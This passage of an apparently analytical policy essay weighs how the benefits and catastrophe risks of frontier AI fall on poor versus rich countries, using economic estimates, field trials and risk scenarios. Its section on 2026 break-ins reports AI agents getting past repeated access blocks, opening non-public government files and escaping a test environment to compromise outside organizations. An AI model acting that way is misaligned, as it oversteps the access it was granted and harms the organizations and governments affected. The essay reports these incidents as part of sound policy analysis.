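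That could still be a very large sum. If OpenAI became worth $10 trillion and the foundation kept its whole stake, that stake would be worth $2.6 trillion, or about $380 for every person in the developing world. For someone who lives on $1,000 a year, that is more than four months' income. But the foundation's directors would decide who received the money, and they have not promised any of it to the people who bear the risk.

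## How far the gains from AI spread

The companies' promises to share would matter much less if the gains from AI reached poor countries anyway. That could happen, because companies that invent something usually keep only a small part of its value. The gap between the countries that build AI and the rest would then be smaller than the complaint suggests. Whether the gains spread this way depends partly on what counts as a gain.

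### Four meanings of benefit

Suppose a Kenyan shopkeeper pays an American company $20 a month for a chatbot. If serving her costs the company $15, its profit is $5. Company profit is the narrowest sense of "benefit", and it is usually what people mean when they complain that a few firms are getting rich.

National income includes wages and taxes as well as profits. American national income includes the salaries of the company's engineers in San Francisco, and Kenya's includes the shopkeeper's extra earnings if the chatbot helps her sell more.

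Users can also get more value from a product than they pay for it. If the shopkeeper would have paid up to $50 a month, she gains $30 a month. Economists call this gain consumer surplus. National income leaves most of it out, so a free chatbot that helps a child with her homework adds almost nothing to the official figures.

The last meaning is strategic power, the ability to decide what other countries and companies can do. OpenAI used this power in 2024, when it cut developers in China off from its models.

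The four meanings overlap, so adding up the gains under each would count some of them twice. Profits, incomes and value to users can rise in every country at once, but one country can have more strategic power only if others have less.

### Why most of the value may go to users

People who expect the gains to spread often cite the Yale economist William Nordhaus. His 2004 working paper estimated how much of the value of new technology innovators kept as profit. In his model, an innovation makes something cheaper to produce. The innovator can keep the savings as profit, or competition can force it to pass them on through lower prices. Nordhaus compared profits with productivity growth in American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. He estimated that innovators kept about 7% of the savings at first, and that their share then shrank by about 20% a year as rivals caught up.

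Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep 2.2% of the value of an innovation over its life. Cafe Hayek's *What a Bargain!* (2004), a blog post, described this as society paying $2.20 for every $100 worth of benefit. Nordhaus acknowledged that the number looks implausibly low. *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary by the NBER, which published his paper, gives his reply that American corporations outside finance had earned only 5.9% a year on their capital over four decades, about what the capital cost them. If they had kept much of the value of their inventions, they should have earned more.

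At the same rate, AI that created $1 trillion of value would bring its inventors $22 billion and leave $978 billion for everyone else. But Nordhaus's figure is an average for a whole economy over half a century, and if a handful of companies lead the AI market, they might keep more. He also did not ask which countries gained. Most of the customers in his data were Americans, so Americans could have received nearly all of the other 97.8%.

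Early figures for AI also suggest that users get most of the value. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated from an online survey that the average American user would want $98 to give up generative AI for a month. With about 82 million users, that put the gain to users at roughly $97 billion for 2024, while companies earned around $7 billion in revenue from these products in the United States. The estimate is probably too high, because people tend to demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. But it would have to be more than ten times too high for the companies' revenue to exceed the gain to users.

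Users in poor countries can get some of this value from the free versions of ChatGPT and several rivals. Developers can also download open-weight models, whose makers publish the numbers the model learned in training, and some have adapted these models to their own regions. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, which can sometimes beat the largest global models in those languages. Open-weight models help even people who never download one, because a company cannot charge much for something a competitor gives away.

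AI has reached poorer countries unusually fast. The steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity about 40, and computers and the internet about 20. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, more than 70% of the traffic came from the United States, but within six months half of it came from middle-income countries. The World Bank found that by 2025 more than half the users of four leading chatbots lived in developing countries.

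Businesses have also been quick to adopt AI. The World Bank surveyed formal firms with at least five workers in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand. About 20% had recently used an AI chatbot, compared with 34% in the United States. Even among Nigerian firms that keep their accounts mainly by hand, 21% used AI in some form.

A country does not have to build frontier AI to use it heavily. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026) ranked the United Arab Emirates first, with 70.1% of working-age people using AI, and the United States 21st, with 31.3%. IT-Online reported that South Africa reached 23.1%, above the world average of 17.8%.

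Some developing countries earn income from the AI boom as suppliers. The World Bank calculates that developing countries, among them China, Mexico, Malaysia and Vietnam, supply about half of the world's exports of products used to build AI systems. A factory worker in Malaysia can therefore gain from American spending on data centers without using a chatbot.

### What trials in poor countries found

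Field trials give a better idea of what users gain from AI than user counts do. In Benin City, Nigeria, researchers held a lottery among students in their first year of senior secondary school. The winners got six weeks of teacher-guided after-school English lessons with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. On a final test that also covered computer skills, they scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the other students. In English alone the difference was 0.23, enough to move an average student past about 9% of her classmates.

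*Unlocking the Potential* (Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues, 2026), a study from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), describes the gain as roughly two years of schooling. The figure is so large partly because students in many Nigerian schools learn little in an ordinary year. Some of the gain may also have come from more teaching time, since the students who lost the lottery got no extra lessons of any kind.

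A trial in Ghana tested Rori, a mathematics tutor that works by text message on basic phones. About 1,000 students in 11 schools took part, and those with access to Rori used it for two half-hour sessions a week. According to the World Bank, they had gained nearly a full year of learning after eight months, at a cost of about $5 per student.

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI to test an assistant that checked clinicians' decisions during a visit and warned them of possible mistakes. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits. Schindler and colleagues report that, in a sample of records judged by independent doctors, clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Patients in the two groups did not clearly differ in how well they felt afterward, so the study is good evidence of better decisions but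 not yet of better health. OpenAI also had an interest in the result.

AI advice does not help everyone. Another Kenyan trial gave 640 small business owners an AI assistant on WhatsApp, and on average it made no difference. Owners who were already doing well improved their results by about 15%, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse. The stronger owners seem to have been better at choosing which advice to follow. If other tools work the same way, AI could raise a poor country's income and still leave its poorest people behind.

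The evidence from farming is promising but weaker. Farmers who received AI advice by text message harvested 16.6% more over one season and earned 23% more than similar farmers who did not. The researchers matched the two groups afterward instead of assigning farmers at random, so those who used the service may have done better because they were more ambitious.

All of these are small programs, and nobody knows how well they would work across a whole country. The World Bank found that only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measured its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of their care. Many places also lack the basic conditions for such programs. In sub-Saharan Africa, about a third of rural schools have no regular electricity, and 89% of ten-year-olds cannot read and understand a simple text, which makes it hard to teach them by text message.

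### The case that the gains are concentrated

The countries that build AI own most of the computing power they need to stay ahead. According to the UN panel, the United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. Sub-Saharan Africa has around 15% of the world's people but less than 1% of global data center capacity. Schindler and colleagues cite United Nations Development Programme figures showing that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have reliable access to the computing power they need. According to the same figures, a specialist in a G7 country can try out a change to a model every 30 minutes during training, while one in Africa may wait six days for a result.

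Investment is just as lopsided. Five American companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) expected to spend more than $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, more than Argentina's GDP. African startups of all kinds raised about $2.2 billion in venture capital in 2024, roughly equal to one day of the five companies' expected spending.

High-income countries have 17% of the world's people but 86% of AI startups, 91% of venture capital and 87% of notable AI models, according to the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025). The figure for models looks out of date, because institutions in China, which is still a middle-income country, produced about a third of the notable models of 2025. But model building remains concentrated, since all countries other than the United States and China together produced only about an eighth.

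Profits are concentrated too, but mostly outside the companies that train models. OpenAI lost about $5 billion in 2024, while Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, made a profit of about $73 billion in the year to January 2025. Foreigners can share in these profits by owning stock, but those who do are mostly rich. Malawi has no sovereign wealth fund, while Norway's owns more than 1% of Nvidia, which gave it a claim on nearly $1 billion of that year's profit, or about $170 for each Norwegian.

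American companies also have most of the users. They received about 93% of visits to the major language-model platforms in August 2025, while Chinese companies received 6%. These figures don't count people who run downloaded models, among whom Chinese companies do much better.

Use of AI is still very unequal. In April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. These figures understate the gap because they leave out people who are not online. Only 23% of people in low-income countries use the internet, so about one person in 600 there used ChatGPT, while almost one in four did in high-income countries.

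About three-quarters of the world's people live in middle-income countries, so half of ChatGPT's traffic, the share claimed for them, would be less than their share of the population. According to the World Bank, their share of the traffic was a little over 40% by mid-2025. If the two figures are comparable, use grew faster in rich countries after the initial surge.

Microsoft's estimates, based mainly on AI activity on Windows devices, show the gap in AI use between the Global North and the Global South growing more recently. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that 24.7% of working-age people in the North and 14.1% in the South used AI in the second half of 2025. By early 2026 the figures were 27.5% and 15.4%, widening the gap from 10.6 percentage points to 12.1. Income explains only part of the gap. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found that people in countries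 such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, use AI less than their income and internet access would predict.

Anthropic's figures for its own model, Claude, show a similar pattern. Singapore uses Claude 4.6 times as much as expected for its working-age population, according to Anthropic's *Economic Index*. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* puts India at 0.27 times the expected use and Nigeria at 0.2 times. Use per working-age person is therefore 23 times as high in Singapore as in Nigeria. Across countries, Anthropic found that 1% more income per person goes with 0.7% more use, so a country ten times as rich would use Claude about five times as much, a smaller gap than the one in income.

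Counts of users also don't measure how much each user gets from AI. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) counts everyone aged 15 to 64 who has used a generative AI product, so a student who asks a chatbot one question counts as much as a programmer who runs agents all day. The World Bank survey found that 42% of medium and large American firms used AI agents or automated whole processes with AI, compared with 14% of such firms in the six developing countries. The gap in chatbot use was proportionally smaller, at 51% to 27%. Poorer countries are catching up fastest in chatbot use, which probably raises productivity less than agents and automation do.

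### What the IMF expects for Africa

The IMF estimates that AI could add about 4% to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over a decade, but this is not a forecast. Schindler and colleagues estimate that the gain would be only 0.4% under today's conditions.

Their method multiplies the share of work that AI can affect, the share of firms that use it, and the savings when they do. If AI could help with 20% of a country's work, 10% of firms used it, and it cut the cost of that work by 10%, productivity would rise by 0.2%. A country where all three numbers are low therefore gains very little. In Africa, about four-fifths of jobs, many of them on farms, currently have little exposure to AI, and fewer than 10% of people use it.

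The 4% depends on several improvements at once:

| Assumption | Added to GDP over ten years |
|---|---|
| Productivity gain under today's conditions | 0.2% |
| AI becomes useful in more kinds of work | 0.3% |
| Use rises to about 40% | 0.8% |
| AI makes farms more productive | 0.8% |
| Firms invest more as productivity rises | 1.9% |
| Total | 4.0% |

Almost half of the total comes from extra investment, which is assumed to follow from higher productivity. That assumption is generous for a region where venture capital has been shrinking and many governments are close to debt distress.

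Electricity is an even bigger problem. About 570 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no access to it. Around 35 million gain access each year, but because the population is growing, the number without it falls by only about 5 million. At that pace, connecting everyone would take more than a century. Some uses of AI don't have to wait for the grid, since a farmer can charge a basic phone from a small solar panel, but data centers and most modern businesses need it.

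On the low estimate, Africa gains 0.4% from frontier AI instead of 4%. The risk of catastrophe at which the gamble breaks even then falls from 1 in 26 to about 1 in 250, so even a small risk would make frontier AI a bad bet for the region.

On the other hand, the estimates could easily be too low. They leave out most of the value that users get for free, and any new medicines or crops that AI helps to invent. Economists also disagree about AI's effect on rich countries. Schindler and colleagues cite one estimate that it will raise American productivity by 0.7% over ten years and another of up to 6%. The exact figure for Chad deserves little weight when experts differ this much about the best-studied economy in the world.

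The World Bank is more optimistic about work. Its *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) estimates that AI could make about 16.2% of jobs in developing countries meaningfully more productive, compared with 18.7% in high-income countries. These figures include jobs whose workers lack electricity or can't afford the tool. The gap in actual use is much larger, and better infrastructure and training could close most of the difference.

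### The United States and Malawi

Comparing a rich country with a very poor one, Malawi, shows how much the spread of AI's gains depends on what counts as a benefit. The figures for Malawi are rough because they apply averages for low-income countries or sub-Saharan Africa to its population of about 22 million.

| Meaning of benefit | United States | Malawi |
|---|---|---|
| Company profit | About $73 billion in a year for Nvidia alone | Almost none |
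| National income after ten years | About $1,300 more per person a year | $2 to $22 more per person a year |
| Value to users | About 80 million ChatGPT users in April 2025 | About 35,000 ChatGPT users in April 2025 |
| Strategic power | About 75% of the largest supercomputers' capacity | None |

The American income figure uses a projection by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group, that AI will add 1.5% to American GDP by 2035. For Malawi, where income is about $550 per person, the range uses the IMF's low figure of 0.4% and its high figure of 4%. With a 4% gain, Malawi would gain more in proportion to its income than the United States, though far less in dollars. It would gain less by both measures if the figure were 0.4%.

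Malawi could catch up most cheaply on value to users. It has about 5 million children in primary school. At the Ghanaian price of $5 each, a year of AI tutoring for all of them would cost $25 million, or about 0.2% of the country's GDP, not counting phones and electricity. Even if the children learned only a third as much as the students in Ghana, this would probably be an excellent use of the money. Dollar figures also understate such gains, because a poor family can't pay much for a lesson, however much it helps their child.

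A similar program would not give Malawi strategic power, and might even reduce its power by making the country's schools depend on an American company. A downloaded model avoids some of this dependence, but the World Bank warns that open models have made up a shrinking share of new notable models since 2020.

The complaint is right about profits and power, and largely right about national income. It is weakest on value to users, because a poor country could gain a great deal from using AI it had no part in building. Malawi, for example, gets some benefit from AI, though it has no control over the technology.

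### Whether more capable AI would spread the same way

This evidence cannot settle how the gains from much more capable AI would spread. Nordhaus studied an economy in which companies needed workers, so people earned wages and could buy the goods that innovation made cheaper. If AI could do most work, cheap goods would help only people who still had an income or a government able to support them. Malawi would also need something to sell abroad to buy AI services, and its cheap labor might no longer be in much demand.

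Nordhaus's result also depends on rivals catching up. If one company's AI became good enough to speed up its own improvement, competitors might never catch up, and the company could keep far more than 2.2% of the gains. If open-weight models stay close behind, the leading company would probably keep very little. His data can't show which will happen.

AI companies have offered most of their best models to anyone who could pay, but they may stop as the models become more dangerous. In April 2026 Anthropic held back its Mythos model from general release for this reason. Such caution may be wise, but it can also make access less equal. A Kenyan hospital, for example, is unlikely to be among the first customers trusted with such a model.

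The history of other technologies is mixed. Anthropic points out that electricity and the combustion engine brought enormous growth but also a great divergence in living standards. More recently, Covid vaccines were extremely valuable to users and cheap to make, yet at the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose, while most people in high-income countries had. Poor countries eventually got vaccines, but many people had died by then.

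There are also reasons to expect the gains from more capable AI to spread more widely than those from today's models. It might speak every language well, need less training to use, and help engineers design cheaper power grids. If it helped find a cure for malaria, the cure would be worth far more in Malawi than in the United States. We can't tell from the trials in Nigeria and Ghana how likely this wider spread is, because they tested tutors built on models from 2024 or earlier. They show that a poor country can gain from AI that its own people can use, but not that it would gain from AI that does most of the world's research and work for someone else.

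## Who would be hurt in an AI catastrophe

Countries that gain little from AI have a weaker complaint about its risks if a catastrophe would do them little harm. People who think the complaint is exaggerated can argue that a catastrophe would hurt the countries that build AI at least as much as the rest. Extinction would kill Americans along with Malawians, and a cyberattack would do more damage in New York, where almost everything depends on computers, than in a village without electricity.

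The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI takes the opposite view but offers little evidence. Its July report states twice that the Global South is disproportionately vulnerable, and in support it cites a dataset of cultural stereotypes, an article on "AI colonialism," and works on AI's water use and critical minerals. None of these measures how well a country would cope with a cyberattack or an epidemic. The claim could still be true, and the answer probably depends on the kind of disaster.

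### If everyone dies

Extinction would take somewhat more years of life from the average Malawian than from the average American, because about half of Malawians are under 18. Otherwise the harm would be equal.

The states that produce AI share the risk of a catastrophe, so they have a selfish reason to be careful. A safety measure that lowered the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save, on average, 340,000 American lives. US agencies have usually valued a life at more than $10 million in safety rules, so the measure would be worth over $3.4 trillion to the United States, even if its government cared nothing for foreigners. A government has no such reason to regulate a factory that pollutes a river just before the river crosses into another country.

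If the American government does too little about the risk of human extinction from AI, the most likely reasons are that its leaders doubt the danger or fear falling behind China, not that they are indifferent to people in countries such as Kenya. A company has worse incentives, because its staff and investors get the profit from a new model but are a tiny fraction of the people it could kill.

The remaining complaint between states is about unequal gains and unequal control. A passenger in a car faces the same chance of dying in a crash as the driver, but can still object if only the driver chooses the speed and gets paid for arriving early.

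When governments of developing countries talk about the worst case, they often mean being left behind for good rather than extinction. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian co-chair of the UN's Dialogue, said these governments worried that AI was developing so fast that they might never catch up, Global Issues reported. Countries could be left behind only if their people survived, so the distribution of harm matters much more for disasters short of extinction.

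### Attacks on computer systems

A frontier model can attack a computer system by finding a flaw in its software and writing a program that exploits it. Models have become much better at this. In one test, AI agents try to reproduce 1,507 known flaws in real software. According to the Panel, the best models succeeded 83.1% of the time in 2026, up from 22.6% a year earlier.

The same ability helps defenders. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 with the help of advanced AI models, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Firefox users in Kenya can get these fixes as soon as users in the United States can, if their devices still receive updates.

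But a published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. The Panel describes a model that used publicly disclosed flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to write reliable programs for taking full control of a machine. Each fix protects the computers that install it from attacks on that flaw, but it makes a ministry that is two years behind on its updates easier to attack.

Poor countries also take longer to recover, partly because they have few incident-response teams. In November 2022 an attack disabled most of the government network in Vanuatu, a Pacific country of about 320,000 people. Officials resorted to pen and paper and private email accounts, and some services were down for about a month. Middle-income countries can struggle too. Earlier that year, criminals attacked more than twenty public institutions in Costa Rica, disrupting tax collection and customs, and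 the president declared a national emergency.

On the other hand, criminals usually target richer victims, and a shop that takes only cash can stay open when the banks have to close. In 2017 NotPetya, a destructive program aimed at Ukraine, spread around the world and caused about $10 billion of damage. Large companies from rich countries, such as the Danish shipping firm Maersk, bore much of the cost. Malawi was less exposed because it had fewer computers.

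A country with few computers can depend on them as much as a country with many. Most Kenyan adults use mobile money, and one company, Safaricom, handles most of the payments. If an attack shut down its service for a week, people in Nairobi and in remote villages would have trouble buying food. The Panel also warns that safeguards against misuse may not fit local conditions, citing AI scams in East Africa that use local languages to target mobile money.

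A large cyberattack would probably cost rich countries the most money, but people in countries like Kenya might suffer most. These countries depend heavily on a few digital systems and have less money and fewer specialists to restore them.

### The break-ins of 2026

The known cases of AI agents breaking into other organizations' computers have mostly involved rich countries. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines met access blocks on an Australian government website, the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. According to the AI Incident Database, it got past repeated blocks, opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server.

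The harm seems to have been small. OpenAI's review found no evidence that its agent had accessed patient records (Compton, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website*, 2026). But Prime Minister Anthony Albanese warned that the agent might have affected other government systems (The Queenslander, *‘Unacceptable’: OpenAI agent hacks Medicare website*, 2026).

The Hugging Face break-in came the next month, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a cyber intelligence agency, identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype. Nine days after OpenAI reported the break-in, Anthropic reported three incidents of its own. According to Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, a model had reached the internet from a partner's test environment and compromised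 three outside organizations.

The directorate published its warning about the Hugging Face break-in on July 24. An OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government system five weeks earlier, but the government apparently did not yet know. OpenAI took nearly three months to disclose it, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). In July, before OpenAI disclosed this, the Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh complained that the country relied on OpenAI's "goodwill" to learn what was happening (SBS News' *'Literally terrifying': Does this 'rogue' experiment offer a glimpse of our future?*).

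Australia's wealth did not prevent the break-in and may have made it more likely. The agent was looking for data on medicine spending, and Australia has a lot of it online. A country that keeps its health records on paper has no health database for an agent to break into.

Wealth mattered more after the breach. Albanese could rebuke OpenAI in front of the world's press, as ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reported, and his government had specialists to investigate. Even so, Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that emails and text messages later revealed delays in Canberra. A poorer government would have had fewer people to work out what the agent had changed and less chance of making OpenAI answer its questions.

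These cases probably leave out some break-ins by agents in poor countries, because a government without security staff is less likely to notice one. Shared software also puts poor countries at risk. Dozens of developing countries run their health statistics on DHIS2, a free system that the University of Oslo maintains. One flaw in it could expose many of them at once, although the university could also fix it for all of them. Hugging Face is based in New York but supplies models to developers everywhere, so an agent that tampered with those models could have harmed people in countries that had nothing to do with OpenAI.

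### Engineered disease

AI could help a person without expert training make a dangerous pathogen, for example by explaining why an experiment failed. The International AI Safety Report 2026 reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models could give novices this kind of help. The Panel found that AI is gradually reducing the expertise such work requires, but that the size of the danger is still poorly understood.

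Some countries are much better prepared for an epidemic than others. The Global Health Security Index scores their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. In the 2021 edition the average score was 38.9 out of 100. The United States came first with 75.9 and Somalia last with 16.0.

These scores did not predict Covid deaths very well. The United States had one of the highest death rates among rich countries. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused 14.9 million excess deaths (deaths beyond the normal number) in 2020 and 2021. The table compares each income group's share of those deaths with its approximate share of the world's population.

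| Countries | Share of population | Share of excess deaths |
|---|---|---|
| High-income | 16% | 15% |
| Upper-middle-income | 32% | 28% |
| Lower-middle-income | 43% | 53% |
| Low-income | 9% | 4% |

On these figures, people in the poorest countries died at less than half the world's average rate, while the rate in lower-middle-income countries was nearly a quarter above average. Many poor countries don't register most deaths, so their estimate is uncertain, but a low death rate is plausible because Covid mainly killed old people and poor countries have few of them.

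An engineered disease might not spare the young. The 1918 influenza killed many young adults and was far deadlier in poor places. In a 2006 article in *The Lancet*, Murray and colleagues compared death records from that pandemic and found that death rates varied more than thirtyfold between populations, with income explaining a large part of the difference. They estimated that a similar virus in 2004 would have killed 62 million people, 96% of them in developing countries. The estimate assumes that modern medicine would not have helped, though poor countries have the least access to it.

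The most useful comparison is therefore a disease that kills people of all ages. Rich countries could use intensive care, keep people at home with government support and buy the first vaccines, as they did during Covid. AI could make up for some of the missing doctors, but not yet in every language, and translation mistakes could kill people in an outbreak. The Panel reports that machine translation into Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people in Eritrea and Ethiopia speak, has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides."

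Remoteness can protect a small country better than wealth can. Tuvalu kept Covid from spreading on its islands until late 2022, by which time most adults had received a vaccine. But it still needed ships to bring food and fuel, and a deadlier disease might leave nobody willing to sail them.

This is the strongest evidence that a survivable catastrophe would hurt poor countries more than rich ones. The main exception is a disease that mostly kills old people.

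### War

AI could start a war if a faulty system gave a false warning of an attack, or if a government mistook a runaway agent for a foreign attack. It could also make wars easier to fight, which matters most for poor countries, because most wars now take place there.

The UN's scientific panel can provide little evidence on who would be hurt in an AI catastrophe, because the General Assembly restricted it to civilian uses of AI. Developing countries fought for an independent source of evidence, but the panel may not assess military AI, including autonomous weapons, which is one of the most likely ways for AI to kill large numbers of their people.

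In a war between the great powers, Americans and Chinese would be the first targets. There would be little reason to attack a country without military bases, nuclear weapons or large data centers, but its people could still starve. Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Nature Food* that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people. Most would die of hunger, many of them far from the fighting, because smoke would block sunlight and ruin harvests. These estimates depend heavily on how much would burn and how governments would share food.

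Smaller wars can also hurt people who have no part in them. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Somalia got about 90% of its wheat from those two countries, and the war made bread more expensive during a severe drought. Australia grows far more grain than it eats, and it did much better than most countries in Xia and colleagues' model. How badly a war hurts a country depends more on whether it has farmland and money to buy food than on whether it has AI.

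### Lost jobs and exports

Rich countries have more of the office jobs that AI can do, so they might seem to have more to lose. A farmer in Malawi, for example, is unlikely to lose her job to a chatbot. The Panel cites research in Latin America showing that the jobs most exposed to generative AI belong mainly to urban, educated people in formal employment.

In early studies, employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by about 15% relative to other work. In Denmark, researchers found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. But most studies cover rich countries and large firms, and about two-thirds of the world's workers live elsewhere. The South Centre (2026) urged the panel in April to address AI's impacts on developing and least developed countries, but the data needed to do so hardly exist.

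Averages also hide the danger for countries that export office work. Call centers and other outsourcing companies in the Philippines employ about 1.8 million people and earned roughly $38 billion in 2024, about 8% of the country's GDP. If AI took half of that business, the Philippines would lose about $19 billion a year. The companies' foreign customers would keep most of the savings, and the country would have fewer dollars to pay for imported fuel and medicine.

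When an American company replaces American workers, the U.S. government can tax the savings and support the people who lost their jobs. The Philippine government can't tax an insurance company in Ohio that has stopped using a call center in Manila. The Panel points out that governments that rely on taxing labor could also lose revenue, which is a problem for many rich countries. But if AI did nearly all work, the United States could tax the companies that owned the AI, and the Philippines mostly could not.

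Poor governments also have less money for emergencies. According to the International Monetary Fund, governments in advanced economies provided extra spending and tax relief worth nearly 13% of GDP in the first year of Covid, while those in low-income countries provided less than 2%. A sudden loss of exports would be harder to survive than a slow one, because it would leave no time to train people or find other things to sell.

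Gill, the UN's technology envoy, warned in a UN press release that AI can displace workers and widen inequality where institutions and skills are missing. The warning applies more to the Philippines than to Malawi, where tobacco brings in about half of export earnings and few people work in offices. The countries with the most to lose may be those that have partly escaped poverty by selling services that AI can now provide.

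### Whether protection would arrive late

Companies and governments will probably fail to contain every dangerous model, which is why many people who work on AI policy also recommend resilience. This means preparing society to limit the damage, for example by securing power grids, watching for new diseases and stockpiling medical supplies. Resilience could save many lives, but it could also make the risk more unequal if rich countries get it years before everyone else.

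Some protections spread quickly between countries. A software fix costs almost nothing to copy, and other countries can adopt a good procedure for checking orders of dangerous DNA without inventing their own. Building hospitals and laboratories and training power engineers takes much longer. Governments can buy some of what they lack if they can afford it, but they may then depend on the country whose companies created the danger.

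Access to AI for cyber defense has also been unequal. In April 2026 AI developers gave their strongest tools for finding software flaws to a select group that included major technology and financial institutions. This indirectly protects poor countries, because a bank in Lilongwe uses much of the same software as a bank in London, but it doesn't protect programs that only the bank in Lilongwe uses unless somebody there also gets the tools.

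Delay in preparing matters most when a company decides whether to release a model. Suppose a new model creates a 2% chance each year of a serious attack on any country that has not prepared for it. The United States needs six months to prepare and Kenya needs three years. If the company releases the model at once, the total risk before each country is prepared is about 1% for the United States and 6% for Kenya. If it waits six months, the American risk disappears, but Kenya's falls only to about 5%. An American official could then truthfully say that the United States was ready, while Kenyans still faced most of the original risk.

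These numbers are invented. Poor countries do not always have to wait. AI systems already monitor food supplies in more than 90 countries. The Panel reports evidence from 12 countries that aid triggered by early warnings, such as cash sent before a drought peaks, can improve families' diets and keep them from selling their possessions. This protection arrived early because aid agencies paid for it and worked with national institutions.

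A company could also wait the full three years until Kenya was ready. That would protect Kenyans from the attack but keep the model out of Kenyan clinics and schools. Paying for Kenya's defenses sooner would usually be better for Kenyans than making them wait.

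## Whether states can demand access and object to the risk

A Kenyan health minister might ask OpenAI for cheaper access to its models and also complain that those models endanger Kenyans. These positions can look inconsistent, because the request seems to endorse AI companies' work while the complaint seems to call for restraint. Wider access also gives more people dangerous abilities.

A state can usually demand access to AI and object to its risks without contradicting itself. People who live beside a nuclear power plant can likewise ask for both cheaper electricity and stricter inspections. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, and that this differs from a claim to help govern it or to have someone control its risks. A person can consistently make all three claims.

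Their examples also suggest why granting access to AI is difficult. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps and kept them secret for more than three generations, while women and babies died in births that forceps could have made safer. In 1959 Volvo developed the modern seat belt and let other carmakers use the design for free. Governments that ask for access want AI companies to share their models as Volvo shared its design. But unlike a seat belt, a model can be useful to attackers, since one that helps a hospital find flaws in its software can help a criminal find them too.

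### Where the demands conflict

A state's request to use finished models conflicts very little with a request for restraint in training stronger ones. A clinic in Nairobi can use this year's model even if nobody ever trains a better one. The clinic's fees help pay for the next model, but most developing countries spend too little on AI for this to matter. India may be an exception because it has so many users.

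Demanding access conflicts with objecting to the risk when a government wants its own copy of the most capable models, or the means to build them. Dennis and Manning describe two ways sharing can add to the danger. More people could misuse AI, for example to develop biological weapons. More companies could also compete at the frontier, and each might test its models less carefully for fear of losing customers to a rival. Misuse could do the most harm in poorer countries, so a government that gets such access may increase the danger to its own people.

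### Pakistan's warning about gatekeeping

Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, tried to hold both positions when he spoke to the Security Council in September 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had recently called on AI developers to slow down until safety work and independent oversight could catch up. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea but did not help work out the details, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*

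Dar accepted much of this. He wanted humans to limit the speed and nature of AI's future capabilities, according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026). He also welcomed the recognition that competition was driving a race nobody could win safely, as The Express Tribune's *Pakistan warns against AI-driven inequality* (2026) reported. Pakistan belongs to the G77, but his objection to the risk was much clearer than anything in the group's July statement.

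He then warned, as Jahangir and Hendrix recorded, that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping." He argued that a safety agenda could become a strategy of technological exclusion if a few countries or companies set the pace while restrictions held everyone else back. He demanded a say because "the risks of uncontrolled AI would be borne by all."

Slowing the leading countries could help Pakistan catch up. AI agents' capacity for software tasks doubles every four to seven months, so a country 18 months behind has agents with between a sixth and a twenty-third of the leaders' capacity. If the leaders stopped for 18 months and the country behind them continued at its old pace, the gap would close. If the leaders also stopped selling it chips, the gap could last indefinitely. Dar was right to distinguish between slowing the leaders and holding back everyone else.

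The harder case is when a country that was behind reaches the limit where the leaders stopped. Letting it go further would end the slowdown, but stopping it would look like gatekeeping. The fairest answer is probably a common safety minimum, with the same tests for everyone who wants to go further. This would still favor the early leaders. It would also let more countries have models at the limit, and a dangerous model could leak or escape from any of them.

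Neither Geo News nor The Express Tribune reports Dar offering to accept any limit on frontier AI for Pakistan itself. On military AI, however, Pakistan has asked for restraint that would apply to its own forces. In November 2026 Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons, told the Council that decisions to use them must stay strictly under human control, according to Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026).

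### India and the Delhi summit

India puts more weight on the right to build AI. Its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told the General Assembly that each nation had a right to develop its own models and that these should be "consistent with its national goals and priorities," which leaves each government to set its own limits.

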